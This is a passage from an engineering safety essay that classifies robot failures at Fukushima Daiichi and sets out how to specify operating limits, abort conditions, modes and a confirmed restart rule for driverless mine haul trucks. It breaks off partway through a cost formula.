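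On 24 July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, Australia, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). Less than two weeks later, NBN News' *Investigation into death of Hunter mine worker* (2026) reported that a truck had hit and killed a 59-year-old at work in the Upper Hunter region of New South Wales. Neither outlet mentioned whether the truck had a driver, so the deaths should not count for or against automation until investigators establish that.

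Even if driverless trucks have caused no deaths, this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because deaths were rare with manned trucks too. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. If manned trucks doing the same work would have caused one fatal incident on average, equally safe driverless trucks would have a 37% chance of causing none. If manned trucks would have caused three, that chance drops to 5%, and the absence of deaths becomes fairly good evidence that driverless trucks are safer. Working out which case applies would require the fatality rate per hour for manned trucks and the total hours that driverless trucks have worked near people.

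## Failures of robots sent into damaged reactors and nuclear waste plants

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and the fuel in three of its reactors melted. About 880 tonnes of debris, a mixture of fuel and the metal around it, is still inside. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has sent in dozens of robots and published detailed reports on several that failed. The failures described here led to lost robots, blocked routes, or extra radiation doses for the workers who had to put things right. None is known to have injured anyone.

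### Quince, October 2011

Japanese researchers developed Quince, a 26-kilogram tracked robot, for rescue work. On 20 October 2011 it finished a survey on the fifth floor of the reactor 2 building, then stopped responding on the third floor on its way back, according to Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*. It communicated by cable because wireless signals could not reach it inside the building. The trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* reported that the cable had snagged.

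Radiation was almost certainly not the cause. An earlier report in Nuclear Engineering International gives dose rates of 9 to 40 millisieverts an hour on the robot's route. Ordinary cameras have survived more than 100 sieverts in tests, and a robot would take more than three months to accumulate that dose at the higher rate. Kawatsuma reports in *Nuclearized Robotics* that more than 20 robots took part in the emergency response that year, that two did not return, and that radiation caused no accidents.

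Quince was probably lost because of a specification failure. Neither magazine report mentions a defect in the cable, and another Quince would probably have snagged on the same stairs. The planned operating envelope wrongly assumed that the cable would run freely over several floors in both directions. The two Quinces in use by 2012 had automatic cable winders, which corrected the design. However, Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, lists operator errors among the direct causes of robot failures at Fukushima, and a driver could have caught the cable by taking a corner badly.

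### A crawler stuck in a grating, April 2015

On 10 April 2015 TEPCO sent a robot into reactor 1's containment vessel, the shell around the reactor. The robot was about 60 centimetres long and entered through a narrow pipe as a straight tube. It then folded into a U-shaped crawler and drove along a metal grating. It got stuck after about three hours, having surveyed 14 of the 18 planned points.

A fallen object had blocked the narrowest part of the planned route, so the operators followed their procedure and chose another way round (TEPCO, 2015). Using a mock-up, TEPCO later concluded that one of the robot's left crawlers had probably slipped off at a cutout in the grating, and that a right crawler had then dropped into a gap between two sections while the operators tried to free the left one.

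In the presentation *Challenges for Fuel debris retrieval with Robotics technologies at Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, TEPCO engineer Kondo (2016) explains that the planners had expected gaps, allowed a margin for them and trained the operators. But they had no detailed drawings of the grating, and the real gap was larger than the one they had simulated. The robot's parts worked, so this was a specification failure in the operating envelope.

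The procedure may also have been wrong. TEPCO's instruction for the next robot was "When in doubt, stop the operation and study how to handle the situation." The first run had shown that such a robot could withstand a few more days of radiation, so its operators had time to stop and think. If the first crew believed that radiation would soon disable their robot, they had a reason to keep driving.

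Kondo describes a second job that went wrong because of unknown conditions. At reactor 2, a remotely operated machine was supposed to clear a wall of concrete blocks in front of an opening into the containment vessel. Rust had stuck some blocks together, and there were steel plates that nobody expected. After 128 blocks had come out, seven blocks and a plate remained, and people had to finish the job with heavy machinery. Participants at the 2019 workshop in Luckcuck's report feared this outcome, in which a failed robot brings people back into the hazard.

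### Two robots in reactor 2, February 2017

A rail behind that wall leads to the space directly under the reactor, where TEPCO expected to find melted fuel. According to TEPCO's *2号機原子炉格納容器内部調査について* (2017), the deposits covering the rail were soft on top and stuck firmly underneath. TEPCO planned to clear them with one robot and then explore with a second, nicknamed Scorpion.

The cleaning robot went in on 9 February and cleared about a fifth of the planned area. It ran up onto the deposits, and after about two hours its camera went dark, which TEPCO (2017) attributed to high radiation. The operators pulled it out.

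TEPCO sent Scorpion in a week later, although most of the deposits were still there. The robot weighed about 5 kilograms and was controlled through a cable, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. It drove over the deposits and got further than the cleaning robot had, but then its left crawler belt stopped moving. The operators cut the cable and left Scorpion beside the rail, where it would not obstruct later surveys, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017).

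TEPCO did not explain in its summary why the belt stopped. If deposits jammed it, the loss was a specification failure, because the plan relied on a clearer rail and another Scorpion would have jammed too. If a motor or gear broke, it was a hardware fault. Deposits are the more likely cause because so much of the rail was still covered, but nobody has recovered the robot to check.

### When radiation kills a camera

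As with the tyre that lightning destroyed, the classification depends on whether the part failed within its rating, but this is harder to establish for radiation. Damage builds up with the total dose, so investigators need to know how strong the radiation was and how long the part was exposed. They often have only an estimate of the radiation's strength, and the part may be out of reach or too contaminated to examine.

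If the dose rate is steady, the calculation is a multiplication:

D = R × t

- *D* is the total dose in grays. A gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in a material. The sievert measures harm to people, and for gamma rays the two numbers are about the same.
- *R* is the dose rate in grays per hour.
- *t* is the time in hours.

TEPCO said the cleaning robot and its cameras could withstand 100 sieverts an hour for 10 hours, or about 1,000 grays in total. During the cleaning, TEPCO estimated a dose rate of 650 sieverts an hour. Two hours at that rate gives 1,300 grays, 30% over the rating. On those figures, the camera failed because TEPCO had sent it somewhere too radioactive, which makes this a specification failure.

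Five months later, TEPCO cut its estimate to about 80 grays an hour. The cleaning robot had no radiation meter, and its operators had judged the dose rate from the bright specks that radiation makes in a camera image. TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) traces the overestimate to two errors. First, engineers had counted pixels above a brightness of 70 during calibration, but someone lowered this threshold to 50 to check the equipment where radiation was low, and nobody changed it back before the mission. The software therefore counted too many pixels as radiation. Second, the engineers had calibrated with cobalt-60, but the main source in the vessel was probably caesium-137, which makes more specks at the same dose rate.

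| Estimate | Dose rate, with TEPCO's error range (grays per hour) | Dose after two hours (grays) | Share of the 1,000-gray rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 650 (450–850) | 1,300 (900–1,700) | 130% |
| Threshold corrected | 180 (130–240) | 360 (260–480) | 36% |
| Threshold and radiation source corrected | 80 (50–100) | 160 (100–200) | 16% |

The final estimate is that the camera had received at most a fifth of its rated dose when it failed, and that the dose rate did not exceed the rated 100 grays an hour. The true dose was probably lower, because the estimate assumes that the robot spent the full two hours at the most radioactive spot. The failure should therefore be reclassified as a probable hardware fault.

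The middle row is harder to classify because the total dose is well within 1,000 grays, but the dose rate, 180 grays an hour, is above the rated rate. A buyer should ask the manufacturer whether a rating limits the total dose, the dose rate or both.

The threshold left at 50 was a separate specification failure, because the camera and software did what their settings required. It could also have affected later missions, since a planner who believed the 650 figure would have given a robot with this rating about an hour and a half inside, when the corrected figure allows more than 12 hours. The Japanese government warned at the time, in a note on the IAEA website, that the estimate might contain a large error.

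Scorpion carried dosimeters, but its first reading was wrong too. To save time, TEPCO calculated 210 grays an hour from only two of the robot's four sensors, and one of those two consistently read too high. All four sensors averaged about 70. The dosimeter record covers 78 minutes, which is about 91 grays at that rate. If Scorpion had a radiation rating similar to the cleaning robot's, radiation is unlikely to have stopped its belt.

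Even an accurate dose and a clear rating do not always show whether a failure was a hardware fault or an error in the operating envelope, because identical parts fail at different doses. Asama's slides report a test in which researchers irradiated four cameras of the same model until they failed, at 141, 163, 192 and 224 grays. If the maker had rated the model at the average, 180 grays, the first two failures would count as hardware faults and the other two as errors in the operating envelope, although the cameras and the test were the same. A useful rating has to be some margin below the dose at which the weakest tested unit failed, and four units are too few to show how early others of the same model might fail.

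### The 2024 attempt to retrieve a few grams

TEPCO had planned to start retrieving debris in 2021 with a large robot arm, but the arm was not ready. After three postponements, it turned to a simpler telescopic device, like a fishing rod with a gripper on the end, that could reach up to 22 metres. TEPCO aimed to collect less than 3 grams of debris, enough for a laboratory to analyse. Workers near the reactor had to push the device in with a series of pipes, and operators then controlled it from a room about 400 metres away.

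- *Late July 2024.* Workers bring five push pipes, each 1.5 metres long, into the reactor building and lay them out. Nobody checks the final order, according to ABC News' *A robot resumes mission to retrieve a piece of melted fuel*.
- *22 August.* As the crew prepares to connect the first pipe, somebody notices that it is the second one. The correct pipe is in fourth position, as World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal attempt halted at Fukushima Daiichi* reports. The workers cannot rearrange the pipes within their radiation time limit, and TEPCO stops the operation.
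- *10 September.* Work resumes with the pipes in the right order.
- *14 September.* The gripper touches the debris in a rehearsal.
- *17 September.* Two of the four cameras stop sending pictures. They are the two that show the gripper, so the operators cannot take a sample.
- *17–18 October.* Workers replace both cameras, according to TEPCO's *Completion of the replacement of cameras used for Unit 2 fuel debris* (2024).
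- *28 October.* The device goes back in, as TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) records.
- *7 November.* TEPCO has its first sample, which weighs 0.693 grams.
- *22 April 2025.* A second attempt yields 0.187 grams. TEPCO had fitted new cameras and an improved gripper beforehand, according to TEPCO (2025).

The weights come from Japan's industry ministry, METI (2025). Together the two samples amount to about a billionth of the debris in the three reactors.

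A TEPCO spokesperson called the pipe error "a basic mistake", according to Nuclear Engineering International. None of the device's parts had failed. Workers had laid out the pipes incorrectly, and the plan included no effective check for almost a month. Japan's public broadcaster NHK found that neither TEPCO nor the main contractor had inspected the site in that time, according to Asia Business Daily.

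The record should include both the mistake and the missing check, as with the wrong boundary for the driverless drill. Besides correcting the workers' behaviour, TEPCO put large identification numbers on the pipes and coloured tape on their protective sheets, so that people in full protective equipment could tell the pipes apart, on site or through a camera. This suggests that the pipes had been easy to confuse.

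### What stopped the two cameras

*Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Preparation Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024), a joint report by TEPCO and Japan's decommissioning research institute, IRID, describes how engineers searched for the fault. When they swapped the connections to the video converters, the same two cameras still showed no picture, so the fault was not in the converters or the wiring to the control room. Resistance measurements ruled out broken cables, short circuits and water in the electrical system. The connectors were also sound.

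The engineers then proposed that radiation had charged up the cameras while their power was off:

1. Radiation passes through the camera's semiconductors and creates electric charge.
2. With the power on, the charge drains away. With the power off, it builds up.
3. When someone switches the camera on, the stored charge causes too much current to flow.
4. The voltage drops and the camera's circuits shut down.

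If this explanation was right, leaving the cameras switched on in a less radioactive place might have revived them. TEPCO pulled the device back into its enclosure to try this, and on 4 October it also tried a higher voltage. Neither worked, according to TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024), so either the surge had done permanent damage or the explanation was incomplete. TEPCO still described radiation as only "one of the probable causes" in that document.

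A government official suggested humidity instead, because water constantly cools the debris and the vessel is like a sauna. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO was not convinced, because the cameras and cables were waterproof. The resistance measurements are also evidence against humidity, at least in the cables. *Radiation resistance*, from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), later treated the charging effect as the established cause.

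If charging caused the cameras to fail, and the manufacturer had rated them only for use with the power on, this would be a specification failure. Any camera of the same design would have built up charge in the same way, so the error would be in the rule that let somebody switch the cameras off inside the vessel. The operators could fix it at almost no cost by leaving the power on.

JAEA's document also contains evidence for a hardware fault. In irradiation tests, including some that matched site conditions, radiation resistance in some cases fell short of the manufacturer's specification. A camera that fails below its rated dose is faulty by the rule used here. The failure of the two cameras should stay undecided, because the published reports do not give the dose they received or state whether their rating applied with the power on. Buyers of cameras for this work should ask for test results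 with the power on and off.

Workers also had to get close to the equipment to replace the cameras. They practised on a mock-up to see whether they could do the job through a side hatch while wearing cotton gloves and three layers of rubber gloves. One camera was fixed to the arm, so they had to reach inside the enclosure and cut its cable. A device that was easier to repair would have reduced this work, however one classifies the fault.

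### The large arm goes in, October 2026

On 2 October 2026 TEPCO finally put the large robot arm into reactor 2's containment vessel. According to Asama's slides, the arm weighs 4.6 tonnes, can carry 10 kilograms and is 18 metres long without the wand at its tip. *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* (Jin, 2026) gives the length as 22 metres.

The arm's first job will take about half a year, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). It will use high-pressure water jets to cut away rails and cables in its path, and collect images and 3D data to help design later equipment. TEPCO expects the arm to start removing debris next year, probably several grams.

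The arm should therefore provide the kind of information that planners lacked in 2015 and 2017. Planners are still learning basic facts about the site. TEPCO did not publish the first radiation measurements from inside a melted reactor, rather than the containment vessel around it, until April 2026. Xinhua's *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor* (2026) reported that the levels were "extremely high".

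### How little the robots decided

People drove these robots, chose the routes and decided when to stop. In 2024 they pushed the device into the vessel by hand. Unlike a driverless truck, which has a coordinate to reach, none of the robots had an objective of its own, so an investigator has to look for a specification error in the mission plan, the operators' procedures and the assumptions about the site. The copy test still works if the imaginary copy has the same plan and equally competent operators.

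| Case | What the plan relied on | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quince, 2011 | A cable that runs freely over several floors | The cable snagged | Probably a specification failure |
| Crawler in reactor 1, 2015 | Gaps no larger than those in the simulation | A crawler caught in a larger gap | Specification failure |
| Cleaning robot, 2017 | A camera that lasts 10 hours at 100 grays an hour | The camera went dark after about two hours, at 80 or less | Probably a hardware fault |
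| Scorpion, 2017 | A rail clear enough to drive on | The left belt stopped | Undecided, but more likely a specification failure |
| Push pipes, 2024 | Pipes laid out in the right order | The first pipe was in fourth position | Assembly mistake and a missing check |
| Telescopic device's cameras, 2024 | Cameras that keep working near the debris | Two cameras shut down | Undecided |

In four of the six cases, the main error was probably in the plan or in assumptions about the site, and better components would have helped little. Kondo similarly attributed both cases in his presentation to the "Unknown", meaning missing drawings and differences between documents and the actual plant.

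More autonomy would not necessarily solve this. A robot that plans its own route around a fallen object still needs to know how wide a gap it can cross, and in 2015 the people who could have supplied that figure had it wrong. This may soon matter in practice, because Japan's government and TEPCO plan to use AI-controlled robots for jobs including debris retrieval, according to *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026).

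### Sellafield, Dounreay and the American sites

All six cases come from one power station, Fukushima, so they cannot be used to estimate how often robots fail at Sellafield or Dounreay in Britain, or at the US Department of Energy's cleanup sites. Conditions at Fukushima are also unusual because the robots enter wreckage left by a meltdown. A robot in a waste plant often works in a purpose-built cell whose layout the operator knows. It would probably meet fewer surprises from loose gratings and perhaps more from ageing equipment or poorly recorded waste, but this is a guess.

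Comparing the sites would require the number of missions at each, the number of robots that staff had to abandon or rescue, and the cause each time. For Fukushima, the closest to this is Kawatsuma's count for 2011. Two of more than 20 robots were lost, which is under 10%, and the loss rate per mission is much lower because the robots made several tens of trips. A site with no published losses might have an excellent record or might not publish its losses, so Fukushima's failures are not evidence that another site's robots are safer.

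### Are the robots expendable?

Many of the people who send robots into Fukushima accept losing some of them in order to explore unknown ground. TEPCO intended the 2015 crawler for a single use because of the radiation. The crawler had already sent back temperatures, dose rates and images when it got stuck, and Kondo wrote in a slide on the incident that this "doesn't mean project failed". Japan Press Weekly's *Long and arduous way to decommissioning of Fukushima NPP* (2017), which compared the work with space exploration, quoted a TEPCO official as saying "our efforts have produced good results" on the day the company abandoned Scorpion.

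Kondo describes two engineering approaches. One is to send in fairly simple robots to reduce the unknowns, then design the next robot around what they find, which means replanning after every discovery. The other is to build an "almighty" robot first, with enough power, light and spare capacity for anything. This can fail because the designers do not know what to prepare for, and extra power or light is hard to fit into a machine that has to go through a narrow pipe. He wanted a balance between the two, but anyone who chooses simple robots has to expect to lose some.

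This argument is persuasive for small survey robots. A person could not have gone in their place, and the 2015 crawler provided a measurement of the grating that was not in any drawing. But retrieving a robot can expose workers to radiation. After the cleaning robot came out in 2017, TEPCO sealed it in an acrylic pipe, and the surface still measured 120 millisieverts an hour. At 30 centimetres the reading was about 15 millisieverts an hour, so a worker would reach the planned daily limit of 3 millisieverts in 12 minutes.

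However, TEPCO's dose records do not show that abandoning a robot spares workers much radiation. The highest individual dose was 1.66 millisieverts on the day the cleaning robot came back and 1.56 on the day Scorpion stayed inside, though the average was slightly higher on the Scorpion day. Most of the dose probably came from working beside the vessel, so a failed mission that has to be repeated may expose workers to more radiation than a successful retrieval.

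The comparison with space exploration is also imperfect because a failed robot on a rail can block the next one, which a failed space probe seldom does. TEPCO said it had determined that the cables of the two robots left in reactor 1 would not interfere with later surveys. To keep the way clear, it parked Scorpion to one side, which was possible only because the robot had stopped in a convenient place.

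An expendable robot can still have a bad specification. If TEPCO had recorded the 2015 loss only as acceptable, it might not have rewritten its procedure to tell operators to stop when in doubt. Planners can decide before a mission which losses they would accept and where a robot must not stop, and still investigate every loss.

Operators can cut the cable of a 5-kilogram robot and leave it beside a rail, but they cannot do that with the large arm, which weighs 4.6 tonnes. The arm reaches into the vessel through the same opening that the 2017 and 2024 missions used, so if it jammed there, it could block whatever TEPCO sent to free it. Operators therefore need a way to pull the arm out even after its motors, cameras or control link have failed.

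## Writing limits, restart rules and a safety argument for driverless haulage

Nobody can walk up to the robot arm at Fukushima, but people walk up to haul trucks every day to refuel, repair or recover them. A specification for driverless haulage therefore has to cover the people around the trucks as well as the driving. A mine can write one in this order:

1. Define the autonomous zone and who may enter it.
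2. Analyse the hazards, including commands that are unsafe when every part works.
3. Write each operating limit as a measurement, a trigger and a response.
4. Give every objective a condition that aborts it.
5. Define each mode and whether people may approach a truck in it.
6. Set the restart rule.
7. Control changes to the map and the software.
8. Assemble the argument that the system is safe enough, with its evidence.

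### What the law and the guidance require

Australian states regulate mine safety separately, but most have adopted the same model law, according to Burns (2022) in *NSW Mine Safety Legislation*. Under this law, a mine must eliminate risks to people so far as is reasonably practicable and minimise those that remain. For driverless machines, the 2015 code of practice from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum says operations should be at least as safe as manned ones, even when the trucks lose communication. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) states that no reason for automating justifies an increase in risk to workers.

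A mine has to meet both standards. Even if its driverless trucks injure half as many people as its manned trucks did, it has to adopt a better restart rule unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Western Australian courts may use an approved code of practice as evidence of what was reasonably practicable. A mine can depart from the code only if its method is at least as safe.

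Some of the guidance is old. The international standard for these machines is ISO 17757. Its second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), was confirmed as current in 2024. The New South Wales guideline is still in its first version. Western Australia's code describes approvals under a 1994 Act, although the state has since introduced newer mine safety laws. The regulator last updated the code's web page in February 2025, and the Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) mentions no revision of the code.

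At that meeting, the committee endorsed a different code, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). None of its nine chapters is specifically about driverless trucks, but the code covers any self-propelled machinery. Mine roads count as a "principal mining hazard", one with a reasonable potential to kill several people, so a mine must write a management plan for them.

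The Global Mining Guidelines Group (GMG), a network of mining companies, manufacturers and others, publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Guideline for the Implementation of Autonomous Systems in Mining* (2019) was due for review in 2021, and the law firm Dentons cites a 2024 version. GMG's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023), due for revision every five years, is the most relevant here. It excludes machine learning and decisions that software makes from sensor data, and refers readers to another white paper for those. A mine could therefore follow the whole guideline and still have no method for judging whether its trucks detect obstacles well enough.

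Neither Western Australia's nor New South Wales's guidance requires a full safety case for driverless trucks, though British nuclear sites need one for their work. The Western Australian code requires a "project management plan" for a new mine, or an addendum when an existing mine automates. The plan covers many of the same topics as a safety case, including the system's limitations, its layers of protection and how the mine will investigate failures. In New South Wales, a mine must assess the risks and review its existing hazard plans.

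Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022) reports that Western Australian mines also need a mine safety management system before they start operating. This system describes how a mine manages all its risks, so it does not by itself show that a particular fleet is safe. GMG recommends a safety case to show that, and a mine can require one from its supplier by contract.

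### The zone and the people in it

The main choice is whether to allow manned vehicles on the driverless trucks' roads. Underground mines with driverless loaders usually keep people out of the area where the loaders work. Surface mines can rarely do this, because people have to inspect the area, maintain its roads and operate its excavators. The Western Australian code suggests considering separate roads for light vehicles. These cost money to build, but they remove many of the crossings where collisions happen.

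Where people and trucks share roads, the specification should list who may enter and with what equipment. For example, a water cart could enter if its position unit works, and a visitor's car only behind an escort. Nobody could get out on foot until the controller had suspended the trucks nearby. The NSW Resources Regulator also reminds mines to count people on structures, such as a conveyor over a stockpile.

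The mine also has to choose between an alarm at the boundary, which depends on somebody responding to it, and a locked gate, which stops the vehicle. Neither helps with people or machines already inside the zone, as the excavator at Wilpinjong was, so the control room also needs a live register of everyone in it.

### STPA on one control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure to control something, whether or not a part broke. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) teaches the method using an autonomous work machine as the example. The four steps below apply it to a control room, one truck and one manned car.

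The loss is a death or injury. The hazard is that the truck moves while a person or the car is in its path.

A drawing of the control loop should show that the controller can tell the truck to drive, suspend it or release it, and that the truck reports its position and mode. The car reports its position too, which sets its safety bubble, and its driver can see the truck's permission line. The drawing should also show that the controller can deactivate the car in the system, because doing so can make the truck move.

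*Find the unsafe commands.* Analysts take each command and ask about four ways it could cause the hazard.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from this loop |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The controller does not suspend the truck before sending a fitter to board it |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The controller deactivates the car while its bubble is all that holds the truck |
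| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller releases the truck before the car has backed away |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold on the truck ends when the radio link returns, with the fitter still on the ladder |

Analysts ask why the car might be deactivated. The screen might show that the truck has stopped but not why, the controller might believe that the truck has lost its own link, or the system might accept the deactivation without a warning. Each answer leads to a requirement. Here, the screen must show what is holding each truck, and the system must refuse to deactivate a vehicle whose bubble is holding one.

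The example is seriously simplified because it has only one truck. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat warn that STPA suits fixed, single systems and can miss behaviour that emerges when many machines work together. For instance, closing a road to protect a grader might send a dozen trucks through an intersection where a crew is working.

### What a search for broken parts would have found

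Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, analysts write down how it could fail, what would happen and how serious that would be. A version called FMECA also ranks the failures by importance.

An FMEA of the communications trailer that failed in December 2019 would have recorded that trucks stop when the trailer fails, and might have recommended a backup. A backup would have been useful, because the regulator listed limited network redundancy among the contributory causes. But the analysts would probably have rated the stop as safe and moved on to the next component. The table gives estimates of what each method would have found in this and other cases.

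| Event | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks restart as workers board them, 2019 | The trailer's failure and the lack of a backup | Deactivating a vehicle whose bubble holds a truck |
| Recovered truck enters a passing lane, 2018 | Nothing, if the delay in broadcasting its position was normal | Driving off before other vehicles can detect the truck |
| Truck slides on a wet ramp, 2017 | Worn tyres or weak brakes, but not water on the road | Braking hard when there is little grip |
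| Dozer pushes an excavator, 2019 | The excavator's broken position unit | A reverse command that continues after contact |
| Brake hose bursts (invented) | The hose, its effects and how important they are | The loss of braking, without a ranking |

The STPA column benefits from hindsight, because it is easy to find an unsafe command after an accident. A fairer test is to give several methods to people who do not know what will go wrong. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues came closer to this in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. They held three one-day workshops, one on driverless haulage, each with eight or nine people from industry. The participants tried FMECA, STPA, a simple hazard list called HAZID, and a method called SAfER.

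Analysts use SAfER to identify the strategies a person might use in a situation, such as following the procedure, copying a colleague, guessing or not doing the task. Applying it to someone about to board a truck could reveal that people don't check the mode lights because nobody else does.

No single method was enough. Participants found HAZID easy and good for identifying threats, and they gave SAfER the highest overall rating. But they had only 75 minutes for each method, and the planned agenda put STPA last, after a long day. Their ratings therefore reflect how easy the methods are to pick up more than how many hazards each one finds.

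Hassall and colleagues propose a hybrid method for new systems. Analysts draw the control loop as in STPA, list what could go wrong with each command, and then rank the causes and effects as in FMECA. They add SAfER to cover the people involved. This seems sensible for a mine, because STPA alone produces a long list without showing which items to fix first.

### Limits that a machine can check

A truck cannot check a rule as vague as the Western Australian code's advice on adverse weather. The Global Mining Guidelines Group wants requirements to be specific, measurable, testable and unambiguous. Each limit needs a trigger, a response, and a rule for what to do when the measurement is missing. The numbers below are illustrative.

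| What the mine measures | Trigger | Response | If the measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at the top of a ramp | 2 mm in 10 minutes | Limit on the ramp drops to 18 km/h | Apply the wet limit after 5 minutes |
| Wheel slip | Two trucks slip on the same stretch | Limit there drops to 18 km/h until someone inspects it | Treat the truck as unfit for wet roads |
| Position of a manned vehicle | No report for 3 seconds | Trucks within 200 metres slow down and stop | Same response |
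| Age of the dump-edge survey | More than 12 hours | No new trucks go to that dump | Close the dump |

The 18 km/h limit comes from the earlier calculation for a very slippery 7-degree ramp. The mine also has to analyse the responses for hazards. If the limit drops while a truck is halfway down the ramp, sudden braking could start the slide the limit was meant to prevent. The lower limit should therefore apply before trucks enter the ramp, and trucks already on it should slow gradually.

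Stopping everything is the simplest response, but if a mine does this in every rain shower, its operators will soon want to raise the threshold for stopping. The code allows restricted modes, such as lower speeds, after some less serious events. Gareth Topham, a functional safety specialist at Rio Tinto, told International Mining that people at mines deal with "degraded modes or unexpected situations" every day. He said that removing the driver removes a potential control, and that the mine has to check that the technical replacement reduces the risk enough.

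### Abort conditions and modes

An objective such as "reach this coordinate" needs a condition for abandoning it. For a dozer like the one at Wilpinjong, the instruction could read "Reverse to the back of the slot. Abort on any unexpected contact, or if the dozer moves less than half a metre in two seconds while its tracks are turning. After an abort, cancel the coordinate and wait for an operator." Cancelling the coordinate matters because a dozer that only paused might start driving towards it again.

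The abort condition can also be too sensitive. Dozers push rock, so contact at the blade is normal, and the rule has to distinguish it from contact at the rear. The mine can set the threshold from recordings of a few hundred ordinary passes.

For each mode, the specification has to state whether the truck can move and whether people may approach.

| Mode | Can the truck move by itself? | May a person approach? |
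|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Yes | No |
| Exception | Yes, when the block clears | No |
| Suspended | No | Yes, once the controller confirms the mode and the lights match |
| Manual | No, the person in the cab drives it | Yes, with the driver's agreement |
| Isolated for maintenance | No, a physical lock prevents it | Yes |

The Global Mining Guidelines Group advises mines with several makes of machine to keep lights, sirens and procedures as consistent as possible. If a flashing blue light means "suspended" on one make and "autonomous" on another, trained workers will still sometimes misread it.

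### A restart rule that requires confirmation

The existing rule, "resume when the block clears", fits in five words. A replacement has to be longer because it must define what counts as clear and who decides. The times and distances here are examples for a mine to adjust:

1. A stopped truck may resume by itself only if a vehicle or obstacle blocked it for less than 60 seconds, the system tracked the vehicle or obstacle as it moved away, and no radio link within 100 metres dropped out.
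2. After any other stop, the system cancels the truck's last command and suspends the truck. Deactivating a vehicle, or losing its signal, never counts as the vehicle moving away.
3. Before releasing the truck, a named controller confirms that nobody is on foot within 50 metres. The controller must see the whole area on live cameras or hear from a person who can see it. The operator of every manned machine in the area must also answer from the controls.
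4. The confirmation covers one truck and expires after 60 seconds.
5. On release, the truck sounds its horn and waits 10 seconds before carrying out a new command. If it detects an obstacle in its path, loses its link or receives an emergency stop during the wait, it returns to suspended mode.
6. If nobody can see the whole area, the truck stays suspended.

The 60-second limit in the first clause depends on the zone rules. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 metres in that time, so an automatic restart is safe only if nobody could have started walking from within about that distance. A mine that cannot guarantee this needs a shorter limit.

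The Western Australian code already classifies "starting while 'all clear' not in place" as an uncommanded movement that mines must report. But the code does not define "all clear", and the third clause could serve as the definition.

Controllers could get into the habit of clicking "clear" without looking. At Northparkes, an underground mine with semi-autonomous loaders, operators had to acknowledge so many unimportant alarms that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The mine then reduced the number of alarms. For the same reason, the restart rule exempts short traffic stops. A mine using the rule could also place a dummy near a suspended truck from time to time and record how often controllers notice it.

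### Tests from known incidents

The mine can turn each incident involving a restart into a test on a closed road, with dummies instead of people. It also has to test that trucks still restart when they should.

| Test | Set-up | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Removed bubble (Western Australia, 2019) | A parked car loses its link and its bubble stops a truck for 5 minutes. The controller deactivates the car. | The truck stays suspended |
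| Returning link (Goonyella Riverside, 2023) | The network drops out while a truck is at an excavator with an empty seat, then returns. | The truck stays suspended until the operator answers from the controls |
| Truck behind (Christmas Creek, 2019) | After an outage, the controller tries to reverse a truck towards a parked one. | The truck does not move |
| Ordinary traffic | A water cart crosses in front of a truck and blocks it for 10 seconds. | The truck resumes by itself |
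| Time limit | The cart blocks the truck for 59 seconds, then for 61. | The truck resumes by itself only after 59 seconds |
| Wrong truck | Two suspended trucks stand side by side and the controller confirms one. | Only that truck moves |

The mine should repeat the tests that depend on radio timing. If a truck passes all 60 runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%.

The rule would not have prevented the collision at Wilpinjong, because the dozer never stopped. That collision should be used to test the abort condition instead. The rule would not have prevented the passing-lane collision either, because a person was driving the recovered truck. The mine therefore still needs the brake interlock suggested earlier for that case.

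### What the rule costs

The lost production depends mainly on how many stops need a release and how long each truck waits:

L = (n × w + f × c × k(k + 1)/2) / 60

- *L* is the truck time lost per day, in hours.
- *n* is the number of single trucks that need a release each day. With 25 trucks and two such stops each, it is 50.
- *w* is the extra wait for each of them, here 4 minutes.
- *f* is the number of outages per day that stop the whole fleet, here one a week, or 1/7.
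- *c* is the time to check and release each truck after such an outage, here 1 minute.
- *k* is the number of trucks, 25. The first waits one minute, the second two and so on, which adds up to k(k + 1)/2, or 325 minutes.

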